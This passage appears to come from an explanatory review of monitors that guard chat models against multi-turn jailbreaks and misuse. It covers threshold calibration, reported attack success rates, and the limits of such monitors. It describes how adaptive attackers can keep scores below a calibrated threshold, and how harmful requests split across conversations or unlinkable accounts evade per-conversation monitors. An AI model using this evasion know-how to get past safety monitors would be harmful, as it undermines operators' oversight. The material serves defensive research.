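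The last row uses only 89 attacks and 89 harmless chats, so its figures could be off by about ten percentage points. The test also changed both the attacks and the harmless chats, so either could explain the gap. In the generated data, the harmless user only asks clear questions about a topic, while WildChat users write about almost anything in any style. A score based on distance from typical harmless turns will probably flag many of their chats.

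Against a chat model that kept its usual safety behavior, 51% of the human attacks succeeded without a monitor, and 20% succeeded with one that also halted 5% of harmless chats. The monitor therefore missed nearly two fifths of the attacks that succeeded without it.

We can learn little from these scores about the value of remembering the conversation, because the best classifier and the embedding score both use only the latest turn. In these tests, Conf-Guard was essentially a per-turn filter with a carefully chosen threshold. The same procedure would be a fair way to set thresholds for a finite-state monitor or a running score, but nobody appears to have tried this and compared the false refusals.

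### Attackers who change after calibration

The guarantee assumes that the sample attacks and the new attack are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Attacks drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. Turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker may adapt to the model's replies. For example, a company could hire testers at random from a large pool and let each attack the model in their own way. The guarantee would then cover attacks by other testers from that pool.

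It might not cover people who attack the model after its release. Suppose, in the example with nine attacks, that later attackers learn which conversations the system halts and keep their scores below 0.42. All of their attacks get through, even though the operator followed the procedure correctly. The rank argument fails because a new attack is no longer equally likely to take each of the ten positions.

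In a test of a milder change, the researchers set thresholds using ten attack strategies and then tested three others, including Crescendo. The system usually still stopped the promised share of attacks, but sometimes fell short. The same automated attacker carried out the new strategies and wasn't trying to evade the monitor, so a deliberate attacker could do more damage. The researchers list such changes as a main limitation.

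An operator can collect new attacks and recalculate the threshold, but the attacks found in real traffic are mostly ones that an existing monitor caught. Low-scoring attacks are missing from the sample, so the new threshold will be too lenient. The operator would need another way to find these attacks, such as reviewing a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm or paying testers to evade the current monitor.

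### Misuse split across conversations

A user can also spread harmful requests over separate conversations. If each conversation looks harmless, a monitor that starts afresh with each one can't detect the pattern, whether it uses states, a running score or the full text. None of these conversations has a turn to block under TurnGate's definition, because none gives the user enough information on its own.

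Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well classifiers recognise the pieces of such split requests. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. In a plot of hidden states from Llama 3 8B, the jailbreak prompts were close to requests that models refuse, while most of the pieces were close to requests that models answer. Access to hidden states may therefore help little when the monitor sees only one piece.

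The researchers then had the monitor store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, regardless of age, for a language model to judge together. Storing only the latest requests would lose older evidence, as any sliding window does. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B. The larger model was probably better at recognizing how the requests were related.

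This is useful progress, but false alarms remain a problem. The share of alarms that were correct fell as harmful requests made up less of a user's history. False alarms also add up over a user's conversations, as they do over turns. If 2.4% of harmless conversations trigger a false alarm and errors are independent, about 91% of users with 100 harmless conversations will have at least one. An operator would have to look for a pattern across conversations instead of acting on a single alarm.

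A finite-state monitor or a running score could also carry over from one conversation to the next. Storing one of eight states takes only three bits per user, and the operator wouldn't have to keep the text of old conversations, which would be better for privacy. But a few broad risk levels can't show which pieces the user already has.

All of these methods depend on knowing which conversations belong to the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service can't tell from its records whether one person is combining the answers to requests from accounts it can't link. The service then needs other evidence, such as reliable identity checks.
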